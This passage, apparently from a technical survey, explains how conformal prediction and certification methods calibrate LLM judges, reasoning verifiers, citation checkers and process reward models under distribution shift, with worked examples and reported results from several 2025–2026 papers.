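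The exact method also counts the new case, with its own weight. Its correct verdict is unknown, so the method places its score at infinity, the least favourable value. If the new case is hard, the total weight becomes 103, and the calibration cases at or below the threshold must have at least 90% of that, or 92.7, which leaves at most 7.3 for those above it. If the new case is easy, this limit is 9.55, so the threshold depends slightly on the case being judged. A new case with a weight above about 11 makes up more than a tenth of the total. No finite threshold is then high enough, so the method returns both verdicts, which is sensible because the calibration set barely represents such a case.

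To see why this restores coverage, imagine shuffling the 101 cases so that nobody knows which one came from the target. Let p be the probability density of a case in the source, including its correct verdict. If case i is the new one, the density of the whole collection is

p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z₁₀₁) · w(xᵢ).

Only the last factor depends on which case is new. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore its weight divided by the total weight, so each hard case is six times as likely to be the new one as each easy case. The new score is a random draw from the weighted list of scores, so it falls at or below the weighted 90% point with probability at least 90%. When all weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

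The argument requires covariate shift with overlap, because otherwise the density of a target case is not p times w(x). The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, which cancels in the division.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using 5,000 random splits. They created a shift by sampling some measurements more often than others. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated from unlabelled data gave 91.0%. However, each input had only five numbers, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate than it is for text.

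### What the weighted labels are worth

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative, because a few cases determine much of the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is

100² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 10,000/200 = 50,

so the 100 labels are worth about 50 equally weighted ones. In the airfoil experiment, weighting made coverage vary more from one split to the next. Ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data varied by almost exactly as much when Tibshirani and colleagues cut its calibration set to the effective sample size.

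This variation matters because the 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, and the user has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) examines the coverage that a single calibration set gives. In simulations with 2,000 labels and the exact density ratio, the weighted threshold's coverage was below target for about half of the calibration sets.

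The paper also gives a formula for how much coverage varies between large calibration sets. For the easy and hard cases, it gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 labels without a shift. The 100 labels therefore control coverage about as precisely as 37 labels would without a shift. This is lower than the effective sample size because most of the misses are hard cases, which have large weights.

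A user who wants 90% coverage from the calibration set in hand must aim higher. Pournaderi calculates an increase large enough for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%. With the example's 100 labels, the increase is more than 10 points, so only a set containing both verdicts qualifies. The method could start to exclude verdicts at about 200 labels. Better methods might need fewer, but the paper proves that any rule that sets one threshold will, for some score distributions, miss its coverage target by an amount that depends on the effective sample size.

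Looking only at the largest weight can be too pessimistic. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, so its density ratio is about 21. Under earlier guarantees based on the maximum ratio, the calibration set would count as 21 times smaller than it is. But the subgroup is too small to cause many misses. At a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the most important quantity is the average ratio over the 5% of the target where the ratio is highest, which is only 5.2.

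### Estimating the density ratio

In practice the ratio is unknown, and the usual way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no verdicts. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). In the example, an ideal classifier would give the hard cases a probability of 3/4 and the easy ones 1/3, which yields the correct ratios of 3 and 0.5.

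Lei and Candès showed that errors in the ratio can reduce coverage by at most half their average size. Suppose we estimate that 40% of the target cases are hard, when the true share is 60%. The estimated ratios are 0.75 for easy cases and 2 for hard ones, the average error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and coverage could fall by up to 20 points. The actual loss is often much smaller, because only errors related to the score matter. In one simulation by Pournaderi, an estimate with an average error of 0.69 changed the coverage of any given threshold by at most about 0.3 points. The estimate was still useless for a guarantee about a single calibration set, because its largest weight was 36 instead of the true 4.

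When source and target barely overlap, the classifier's probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the estimated ratios approach 0 and infinity. Tibshirani and colleagues had this problem even with the airfoil data, where a random forest gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Texts from different tasks are much easier to tell apart than the airfoil samples, as Afrin and Shihab's word-count classifier showed.

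Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, explain why fitting a ratio without a limit is risky. If a small region contains many target inputs and few or no source inputs, the fitted ratio there can become almost arbitrarily large. A few calibration cases from that region can then determine the threshold. Wang and Goel therefore cap the ratio during fitting instead of cutting off large ratios afterwards.

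A cap makes the ratio too small in some places, but this bias is easy to estimate because the true ratio averages 1 over the source. If the capped ratio averages 0.96, the cap has removed 4% of the target distribution, and the user can compensate by raising the coverage target by 4 points, plus a margin for estimation error. Capping works well when the large ratios belong to a small part of the target distribution. For the rare subgroup with a ratio of 21, a cap of 1 requires raising the coverage target by only one percentage point. For the easy and hard cases, a cap of 2 lowers the average to 0.8, so the coverage target would have to rise from 90% to 110%, which is impossible.

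Wang and Goel tested the method on wildlife photographs, using calibration and test pictures from different camera locations and aiming for 80% coverage. With ordinary conformal prediction, average coverage fell well short of that target. Weighting worked on average with or without a cap, but coverage in individual trials stayed closest to 80% with a cap. Caps of 40 and 80 were too loose and led to significant undercoverage. The correction for the cap assumes that the fitting procedure can represent the true ratio. If it cannot, coverage may fall short by an amount the user cannot estimate.

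Kernel mean matching weights the calibration cases without using a classifier. It gives each case a weight between zero and a cap, chosen so that the weighted averages of a large family of functions of the input match their averages in the target. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) show in *KMM-CP* that the coverage error depends mainly on the remaining mismatch and the effective sample size. When overlap is poor, there is a tradeoff between reducing the mismatch and keeping the effective sample size large, because matching target inputs that the source lacks requires very large weights on a few cases. Their selective version therefore also chooses which target cases to keep, and gives no prediction set for the others.

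The paper predicts properties of molecules, with the 15% of molecules farthest from the dataset average as the target. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between actual and intended coverage on three of the paper's five tasks.

| Task | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Selective kernel matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
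| Inhibiting HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

On the HIV task, classifier weights did worse than no weights. The selective version did best on every task, but the comparison favours it because its results cover only the target molecules it kept, about half of the total. Even then, its coverage on the third task was off by 21 points. For an LLM judge, the excluded half would go to a person or a stronger judge.

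Basing the ratio on less information also makes it easier to estimate. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Meghrazi and Li (2026) fix the size of the prediction set and use weights to estimate how often the set misses the correct answer. They suggest estimating the ratio from the model's sorted scores alone, which for a judge with two verdicts amounts to its confidence. On digitally corrupted images, this estimated the miss rate more accurately than ratios based on the image model's internal representations. It still tended to understate the miss rate, because a model can be equally confident on clean and corrupted images but wrong more often on the corrupted ones, and weights based on confidence cannot correct for that.

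Meghrazi and Li also show that a better source-versus-target classifier can give a worse estimate. The estimated miss rate depends only on the missed calibration cases' share of the total weight, and in the easy-and-hard example those are the ten cases above 0.7. If the other 90 weights improve, the average error of the weights can fall even while the errors in those ten grow. In one experiment with a shift towards hard inputs, calibrating the classifier reduced the average squared error of the weights but made the estimated miss rate less accurate.

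A high effective sample size is not evidence of overlap either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tried to compare five chat systems on 4,961 prompts by reweighting responses that one of them had already written. It weighted each response by how many times more likely another system was to write it. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing.

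The stabilized weights were nearly equal, but the data still had too few responses like those the other systems would give. For each system that differed meaningfully from the first, only 19% to 49% of the first system's responses fell in the region that would contain 90% of the other system's. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge was right 94% of the time on average. While a policy is in training, its answers keep changing, so overlap changes too, and any weights used to adjust a reward model's intervals go out of date.

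### Covering every plausible mix

Shihab and Afrin simplify the problem by sorting inputs into a few groups and assuming that the density ratio is constant within each. A group's ratio is then its share of the target divided by its share of the source, and counting unlabelled cases is enough to estimate both shares. The simplest version, group plug-in, treats these estimates as exact. CS-WCP instead calculates a confidence interval for each share. It then returns every verdict that weighted conformal prediction would return under at least one combination of ratios that the intervals allow.

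Suppose the intervals place the share of hard cases between 12% and 30% in the source and between 48% and 72% in the target. A sample of 120 unlabelled cases from each would give roughly this precision. The ratio for hard cases then lies between 48/30 = 1.6 and 72/12 = 6, and the ratio for easy cases between 28/88 = 0.32 and 52/70 = 0.74.

Suppose one easy and two hard calibration cases score at least as high as a candidate verdict for a new hard case. With ratios of 0.5 and 3, those three cases and the new one have a combined weight of 0.5 + 6 + 3 = 9.5 out of 103, or 9.2%. This is below 10%, so weighted conformal prediction excludes the verdict. With ratios of 0.32 and 6, the share is 12.1%, so CS-WCP includes it.

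For each candidate verdict, the method checks only one combination of ratios. It uses the highest plausible ratio for groups where extra weight favours including the verdict, and the lowest plausible ratio for the others. If this combination excludes the verdict, every other plausible combination does too.

The guarantee is that coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ,

where α is the tolerated miss rate and δ is the chance that some interval fails to contain the true share. The user chooses both. The other two terms are penalties for ways in which the groups fail to describe the shift:

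- τ measures changes within groups, such as hard questions becoming longer. It is the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event) between the actual target inputs and the source inputs after reweighting by group.
- κ measures conditional shift, as the average change in the probability of each verdict given the input. If the shop's new refund period reverses the correct verdict in 5% of cases, κ is 0.05 and the guaranteed coverage falls by 5 points.

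More unlabelled data would narrow the intervals, but without further assumptions it cannot put an upper limit on either penalty. A nominal guarantee of 90% might therefore be much weaker in practice.

### Results on 672 transfers

Shihab and Afrin tested eight open judges, each with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, that decided whether answers were correct. In each transfer, they calibrated a judge on one mix of cases and tested it on another, with a target coverage of 90%.

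In 336 constructed transfers, only the proportions of the case types changed. Most of these transfers used answers from three language models. In the source, one model supplied 60% of the answers and the others 20% each. In the target, a different model supplied 60%. The remaining transfers mixed accurate and deliberately faulty summaries in the same proportions. The groups were known and no ratio of target share to source share exceeded 3, so τ and κ were zero by design. Most transfers had 150 calibration labels, and weighting them by these ratios reduces the effective sample size to about 73.

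Another 336 transfers moved a judge between natural tasks, for example from arithmetic to conversation summaries. A clustering algorithm sorted the texts into three groups by their words. Here, nothing ensured that the ratio was constant within a group or that the correct verdicts behaved the same way.

The table compares CS-WCP with simpler methods. Size is the average number of verdicts in a set, out of a possible two. A transfer fails if its measured coverage is below 90%.

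| Method and nominal coverage | Constructed: coverage | Size | Failures | Natural: coverage | Size | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, 90% | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| No weights, 92.5% | 97.1% | 1.74 | 16 | 89.8% | 1.65 | 110 |
| No weights, 98% | 99.1% | 1.86 | 1 | 97.1% | 1.88 | 31 |
| Classifier weights, 90% | 95.7% | 1.66 | 38 | 90.0% | 1.65 | 112 |
| Group plug-in, 90% | 96.4% | 1.70 | 28 | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
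| Group plug-in, 92.5% | 97.5% | 1.76 | 8 | 97.0% | 1.89 | 38 |
| CS-WCP, 90% | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |
| Group plug-in tuned on 60 target labels | – | – | – | 98.4% | 1.92 | 11 |

On the constructed transfers, average coverage was above 90% even without weights. CS-WCP mainly reduced the number of failures, from 44 to 13. Some failures are due to chance, since each test had at most 150 cases. Weighting with the exact ratios still left 27 failures, so CS-WCP has fewer failures because its sets are larger rather than because it estimates the mix better. Conformal prediction without weights had 16 failures when its coverage target was 92.5%, with sets of the same average size as CS-WCP's.

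The natural transfers reduced coverage more, to an average of 88.2% without weights. CS-WCP raised it to 96.2%. Classifier weights barely helped, as one would expect if the source and target texts hardly overlap. Simpler methods again did as well as CS-WCP when given a higher coverage target. Group plug-in with a 92.5% target had 38 failures, and conformal prediction without weights with a 98% target had 31, both with sets almost the same size as CS-WCP's.

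These comparisons are somewhat unfair to CS-WCP. Shihab and Afrin fixed its settings in advance, but tried the simpler methods at several levels and then looked at the results. A user without target labels would not know whether to aim for 92.5% or 98%. CS-WCP bases its extra caution on the uncertainty in the counts, although other things can also go wrong on natural tasks.

### What a set size of 1.87 means

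If empty sets were as rare on the natural transfers as on the constructed ones, an average set size of 1.87 means that the judge gave a single verdict in about 13% of cases and abstained, by returning both verdicts, in the other 87%. The answers it abstained on would still have to be checked another way.

The 130 single verdicts would not be especially reliable either. A set with both verdicts always contains the correct one, so every miss comes from a single verdict. Misses made up 3.8% of all cases, or about 29% of the single verdicts. Without weights, the judges gave single verdicts in about 39% of cases, and about 30% of those were wrong. CS-WCP therefore reached its coverage target by giving fewer single verdicts, with almost no change in their error rate. It still did better than chance, since choosing single verdicts by coin toss would require an average set size of 1.92 for the same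 coverage.

On the constructed transfers, CS-WCP gave a single verdict in 25.6% of cases and was wrong in about a tenth of them. The judges were therefore somewhat informative on familiar kinds of case, but much less so when the task changed.

Even without any shift, a weak judge can produce large sets. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) applied conformal prediction to four LLM judges that graded texts for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency. The sets met the 90% coverage target for every judge and criterion. However, the sets for fluency and consistency contained 4.47 to 4.99 grades on average, which is nearly the whole scale, so the grades were of little use.

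Labels from the target improved coverage but not the acceptance rate. When Shihab and Afrin used 60 target labels to tune the group plug-in method, failures fell to 11 and coverage rose to 98.4%. The average set size grew to 1.92, so the judge decided only about 8% of cases, and about a fifth of those verdicts were wrong. The comparison omits the simplest use of the same labels, running ordinary conformal prediction on them alone. Sixty labels are enough to guarantee 90% coverage on average, and the guarantee would require no assumption about the shift because the labels come from the target.

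### An audit that can reject the model but not confirm it

Labels can also show that the assumptions behind the weights are false. Shihab and Afrin divide each group into one or more cells before looking at the audit labels, then compare the source and target shares of correct answers in each cell. All cases in a cell have the same weight, so reweighting cannot change this share. If the shares differ, either the inputs within the cell have changed or the same inputs now have different correct verdicts.

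The size of the difference gives a lower bound on the sum of the two penalties, τ + κ. Suppose a cell contains at least 40% of the target, and the confidence interval for its share of correct answers is 70% to 85% in the source and 40% to 60% in the target. The gap between the intervals is 10 points, so the penalties add up to at least half of 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.02. The true coverage guarantee is then at least 2 points weaker than it would be without the penalties.

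The audit rejected the assumption of equal shares in 71 of the 336 natural transfers and in none of the constructed ones, where the assumption was true. It gave a lower limit above zero in only 16 natural transfers, and in only three after correction for multiple tests. The highest lower limit was 0.074.

The other 265 natural transfers produced no rejection, but this is weak evidence that the weights were adequate. The audit had 120 labels from each side. If these were spread evenly over three cells, each cell would have 40 from each side, and a 95% confidence interval around a share of 50% would extend about 16 points in either direction. The intervals could overlap even if the true shares differed by 20 or 30 points. Even with unlimited labels, the audit could miss opposite changes within a cell that cancel out. For example, the judge might receive more correct answers about history and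 fewer about law, leaving the overall share unchanged. A rejection also doesn't distinguish a poor choice of groups from a conditional shift.

Landesberg and Narayan use a similar audit to decide when to stop relying on a judge. They learn how the judge's scores relate to the verdicts of GPT-5, a more expensive model, on responses from one chat system. For every other system, they use a small sample of GPT-5's verdicts to test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. The calibration passed for three systems and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. When a system fails, they either recalibrate with new labels or refuse to estimate its quality. Passing this test doesn't prove that a judge is reliable either, since one that overrates long responses and underrates short ones could still be right on average.

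## Checkers of reasoning certified from a few dozen labels

The prediction sets in the previous section met their coverage target on natural tasks even though about 29% of the single verdicts were wrong. Anyone who plans to accept answers without further checks would rather have a limit on the selective error, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A certificate gives such a limit at a stated confidence level, for example 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. But certificates require labelled examples, and an expert may need a long time to grade one chain of reasoning.

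Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested how well certificates work when labels are scarce. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters attempted school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and, for later tests, from other benchmarks. The study has about 37,000 graded traces, each consisting of a model's written reasoning and final answer. After Balaji set problems aside for training and testing the verifiers, each model had 67 to 158 GSM8K problems left for calibration. A program can grade GSM8K answers, so the study uses the benchmark as a stand-in for tasks that need a human grader.

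The verifiers are small classifiers that predict whether a trace's final answer is correct, each using one of five signals. The first is the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. The second and third come from translating the model's internal activations into words and tracking how those words change from step to step. The fourth comes from numerical representations of the written sentences, and the fifth from a probe that reads the activations directly. Most of the results below cover 21 pairs of model and signal, using only confidence, one of the translation signals and the probe.

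### How the certificate works

The user chooses a target α for the selective error and an acceptable probability δ that the certificate is wrong. Balaji set δ to 10%.

1. Sort the calibration traces from the highest score to the lowest. Fix up to 20 candidate thresholds by rank before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, count the traces above it and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ/G, where G is the number of candidates.
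4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound does not exceed α. If no threshold qualifies, issue no certificate and accept nothing.

The binomial distribution applies because the traces above a given threshold are independent draws from those the verifier would accept, and each is wrong with probability equal to the selective error. Several traces of the same problem would not be independent, so Balaji used one trace per problem.

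Dividing δ by G corrects for trying several thresholds. With 20 candidate thresholds, each unsuitable one has at most a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 10%.

### The minimum number of labels

The smallest set that can support a certificate contains no errors. If the true error rate is α, the probability of seeing no errors in m accepted traces is (1 − α)ᵐ. The certificate requires this probability to be at most δ/G, which gives

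m ≥ ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

For a 10% error target, 90% confidence and 20 candidate thresholds, the minimum is ln(200)/0.105 = 50.3, or 51 accepted traces without a single error. With only one candidate threshold, it is ln(10)/0.105 = 21.9, or 22 traces. For a 5% target and 20 thresholds, it is 104 traces, more than four of the seven models have in their whole calibration sets.

Errors among the accepted traces quickly raise the number of labels needed for certification. At the 10% target with 20 thresholds, one error raises the minimum from 51 to 72. If 5% of the accepted traces are wrong, half the permitted rate, certification requires about 195 accepted traces. These numbers count only traces above the threshold, so a verifier that accepts half of all traces requires about twice as many labels.

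Accurate models are the hardest to certify usefully. A target is informative only if it is below the base error, the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, because accepting every answer would meet any higher target. Qwen3-8B had a base error of about 9% and 74 calibration problems. Even with a target equal to the base error, the 58 highest-scoring traces would all have to be correct, though roughly seven of the 74 were wrong. The procedure issued a certificate for this model in only 2% to 5% of random calibration sets, depending on the signal.

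A different formula for the upper bound would not help. The exact binomial bound is the tightest available for such counts without adding randomness. Balaji tried two alternatives, and both led to fewer accepted traces for every pair of model and signal.

For each new trace, conformal selection calculates the share of incorrect calibration traces that score at least as high, counting the new trace as one of them. With 25 incorrect calibration traces, this share is at least 1/26, or 3.8%. To keep the expected share of errors among accepted traces below 10%, the method can accept a group only if each trace's share is at most 10% times the fraction of new traces in the group. It must therefore accept at least 38.5% of the new traces or none. This minimum rises when the calibration set contains fewer errors, as it does when the model is more accurate. With the target equal to the base error,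 the method accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average.

### Valid procedures that issue wrong certificates

The guarantee is that a procedure issues a wrong certificate with probability at most δ. This probability includes the calibration sets that yield no certificate, which count as successes. A user who receives a certificate needs a different probability, namely the chance that it is wrong given that the procedure issued it. Dividing by the probability of issue gives

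P(wrong, given issued) ≤ δ / P(issued).

If δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate half the time, at most 20% of the certificates are wrong. If it issues one at most 10% of the time, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the certificates users receive.

A certification procedure can be valid even if every certificate it issues is wrong. Suppose 12% of accepted traces are wrong at every threshold, the target error rate is 10%, and the procedure issues a certificate only if 51 accepted traces contain no error. It then issues a certificate with probability 0.88⁵¹, or about 0.15%, and is valid because it abstains the rest of the time.

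Real test sets are too small to show whether a particular certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated verifiers whose true error is known. The scores of correct and incorrect traces followed two overlapping bell curves, and Balaji drew 20,000 random calibration sets for each setting. The table shows five of the settings.

| Base error | AUROC | Calibration traces | Target | Certificates issued | Wrong, among all calibration sets | Wrong, among certificates issued |
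|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |

The overall failure rate never exceeded 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%, but up to 69% of the certificates issued were wrong, excluding the last row. The 100% in that row means little by itself because the procedure issued only two certificates.

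Most of the wrong certificates missed their target narrowly. In the row with 69%, the wrong certificates had a median true error of about 12.2%, against a target of 11%. Users could often tolerate an error that size, but it would be a problem if they believed the certificate ruled it out with 90% confidence.

On the real data, with the target at three quarters of the base error, the procedure issued a certificate at most 10% of the time for 15 of the 21 pairs. Its average acceptance rate was 5%. Balaji therefore recommends reporting how often a procedure issues certificates alongside its acceptance rate. The next section describes another remedy, which is to make a minimum acceptance rate part of the guarantee.

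### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Many of the labels are needed only because δ is divided among 20 thresholds. Balaji's improved procedure, FS-floor, tests thresholds one after another, each at the full δ of 10%. It takes the thresholds from the verifier's training data, so the calibration labels don't influence them. It starts with the strictest threshold and moves to laxer ones, stops at the first that fails, and uses the last that passed.

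No correction for testing several thresholds is necessary, because the procedure can certify an unsuitable threshold only if it passes the first one in the sequence whose true selective error exceeds the target. This happens with probability at most 10%. The bound holds even if the selective error does not rise steadily as the threshold falls.

The strictest threshold accepts 2% of traces, about three out of 154, which is too few to support a certificate, so a sequence of tests that began there would stop at once. For a 10% target, testing must start at a threshold where the verifier accepts at least 22 calibration traces. A test on 22 traces fails if even one is wrong, while a test on 66 tolerates three errors. Balaji therefore started with one to four times the minimum number of accepted traces, choosing the multiple for each verifier by simulation before using any calibration labels.

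The table compares the two procedures on the real traces, averaged over the 21 pairs.

| Target | Acceptance rate, correction for 20 thresholds | Acceptance rate, fixed order | Certificates issued, correction for 20 thresholds | Certificates issued, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| Three quarters of base error | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| Half of base error | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

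The fixed order accepted more traces for every pair at every target, partly because it uses more of the permitted 10%. In the simulated setting with an AUROC of 0.71 and an 8% target, it issued certificates in 12% of cases instead of 0.5%, and about 18% of those certificates were wrong instead of 52%. At the 12% target, it issued certificates in 40% of cases instead of 11%, but about 10% of them were wrong instead of 1.6%. FS-floor does not directly control the share of issued certificates that are wrong.

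Improving how well a verifier ranks traces can save more labels than improving the certification procedure. In simulations with a base error of 16% and a target error of 12%, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.76 let FS-floor issue certificates most of the time with about 200 labelled problems and accept half of the traces with about 500. At an AUROC of 0.66, the acceptance rate stayed below half even with 3,000 problems. On real traces, with the original procedure and a target equal to the base error, the probe accepted 1.8 times as many traces as the confidence signal on average. However, people cannot easily inspect what the probe relies on. When Balaji used a linear model to reconstruct the probe's scores from 119 readable features, the part of the scores that the model missed still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

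Before anyone labels the calibration set, the same kind of simulation can forecast how often a verifier will be certified. At three quarters of the base error, the forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average, a large error given that the actual rate averaged 28%. They still ranked the pairs fairly well, so a user could identify those with almost no chance of certification before collecting labels.

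### The same threshold on new tasks

Balaji then applied the verifiers and thresholds from GSM8K, unchanged, to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, which covered science, common sense, multi-step yes-or-no questions and logic puzzles. The tests covered 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal. The target was each model's base error on GSM8K.

The error among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the model's base error on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where the new task was easier. Accepting every answer would also have met the target in those 27, so they don't show that the certificate works. Across all combinations, the median error among accepted traces was 94% of the new task's base error, so accepting only high-scoring traces was little better than accepting everything.

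The probe on Qwen3.5-4B was among the best verifiers on GSM8K. The table shows its results with a target of 16%.

| Benchmark | Error among all answers | Error among accepted answers | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16% | 9% | 72% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 7% | 6% | 60% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 15% | 52% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic) | 19% | 17% | 60% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 33% | 29% | 59% |

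On GSM8K, the probe's threshold nearly halved the error, but on StrategyQA it lowered the error only from 33% to 29%. The probe had become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. A change in the share of correct answers would not alone explain the smaller improvement, because if the probe still ranked answers well, the ones it accepted would be much more accurate than average. Across the 72 combinations, the threshold reduced error less where the AUROC was lower.

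The acceptance rate did not reveal the difference in error. The probe accepted 60% of answers on the science questions and 59% on StrategyQA, but the error among accepted answers was 6% on the science questions and 29% on StrategyQA. Using the verifier can also shift the distribution of answers, as when a system submits only the highest-scoring of many traces, which is covered in a later section.

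### Certified beginnings of a solution

A long solution with one mistake may still be useful up to that mistake. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that certifies the beginning of a solution and passes the rest on for repair. A verifier gives every step a risk score, and the method keeps all steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. The method fails if the steps it keeps contain an error.

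To set the threshold, the method counts failures on labelled solutions and picks the highest threshold at which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. With 99 solutions and a 5% target, this allows four failures. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the part of a solution the method keeps, so each solution has a threshold at which the method starts to fail on it. These thresholds serve as the scores in split conformal prediction, so if a new solution is exchangeable with the other 99, the method fails on it with probability at most 5%.

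This method can work with only 19 labelled solutions at a 5% target, compared with 104 accepted traces for Balaji's original certificate. But its guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over calibration sets instead of with 90% confidence, and a solution counts as a success even if the method keeps none of it.

When Cheung and colleagues calibrated and tested the method on the same kind of problem, its failure rate was between 4.3% and 5.1% on each of six datasets. When they trained and calibrated it on arithmetic expressions and applied it to GSM8K, it failed on 14.8% of solutions. In the opposite direction, the failure rate was 5.1%.

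The better result in the second direction is weak evidence of successful transfer, because only about 8% of the arithmetic solutions contained any error, compared with about 21% of the GSM8K solutions. Keeping every arithmetic solution in full would have produced a failure rate of about 8%. As in Balaji's experiment, the outcome depended heavily on whether the new task was easier or harder.

A change in difficulty within one kind of problem could have a similar effect. With a single threshold for all arithmetic problems, the failure rate was about 2% at the two lower levels of complexity, 5.6% at the next and 7.3% at the highest. For arithmetic and GSM8K together, it was 2.8% for solutions of two to five steps and 9.7% for those with ten or more. If users began to send mainly problems with long solutions, the average failure rate would exceed 5%, as can happen to an LLM judge when its mix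 of tasks changes. Separate thresholds for short and long solutions would address this if each group had enough labels.

### A citation checker calibrated on easy mistakes

A certified checker can also fail when the topic stays much the same but the mistakes become subtler. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that read research papers and write answers with citations. Its checker, a 3-billion-parameter language model, scores whether the cited passage supports the claim, and a person reviews every citation that scores at or below a threshold.

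The method sets its threshold using only unsupported citations, so that it catches at least 90% of them on average. It uses the same rank rule as split conformal prediction. Because supported citations don't affect the threshold, the guarantee holds under pure label shift, where only the proportion of unsupported citations changes, but not if the unsupported citations themselves change.

For calibration, Goo and colleagues paired answers to questions about a research paper with irrelevant passages from the same paper. The checker gave these 1,375 pairs an average score of 0.20, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them. They then used 71 pairs from another dataset in which people had judged that the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. These pairs averaged 0.50, and the same threshold caught only 37% of them (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%). They are deliberately hard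 because the passages contradict the claims, and Goo and colleagues expect real mistakes to fall between the two sets.

Setting the threshold on the harder pairs raised it to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate. It also meant flagging about 46% of all citations, compared with 3% to 6% at the old threshold for the two citation systems the researchers audited. Recalibration restored the guarantee, but the checker still did poorly at telling supported citations from subtle mistakes.

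Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use and recalibrating on the unsupported ones. A random sample of all citations would be safer, because flagged citations all score at or below the old threshold and so can never show that it should be higher.

However, a random sample contains few mistakes. If 5% of citations are unsupported, 200 labels would include about ten unsupported citations. Nine are enough for an average guarantee of 90%, but the threshold would be close to the highest score among them and would vary greatly from sample to sample. Collecting 200 unsupported examples at that rate would take about 4,000 labels.

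### Process reward models that overstate success

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, also become less reliable on harder problems. Developers often read the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the correct answer. This probability depends on which language model continues, but the reward model does not receive that information.

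In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the true probability of reaching a correct answer from a given step by having language models continue from that step several times and counting the correct answers. They tested a leading open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on six language models. Its scores were usually too high, and more so on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, than on MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data. The average gap between the scores and the actual success rates, measured within groups of similar scores, ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME.

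These errors matter when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. This is 21 attempts at p = 0.2 and one at p = 0.99. On MATH500, the uncorrected scores led to about one attempt per problem, and the smallest language model answered 23% of problems correctly, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts. With corrected scores, it answered 46% correctly using 64% as many attempts as that fixed baseline.

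Park and colleagues correct the scores with quantile regression. They replace the reward model's last layer with one that estimates several quantiles of the success probability, such as the values it falls below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the layer learns a cautious lower estimate. They trained on 500 problems like those in MATH500 and no AIME problems.

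The correction reduced the average gap to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and between 0.004 and 0.10 on AIME. Simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, apply the same adjustment to every problem with a given score, and usually did worse on AIME. The new layer can account for the problem and how far the solution has progressed.

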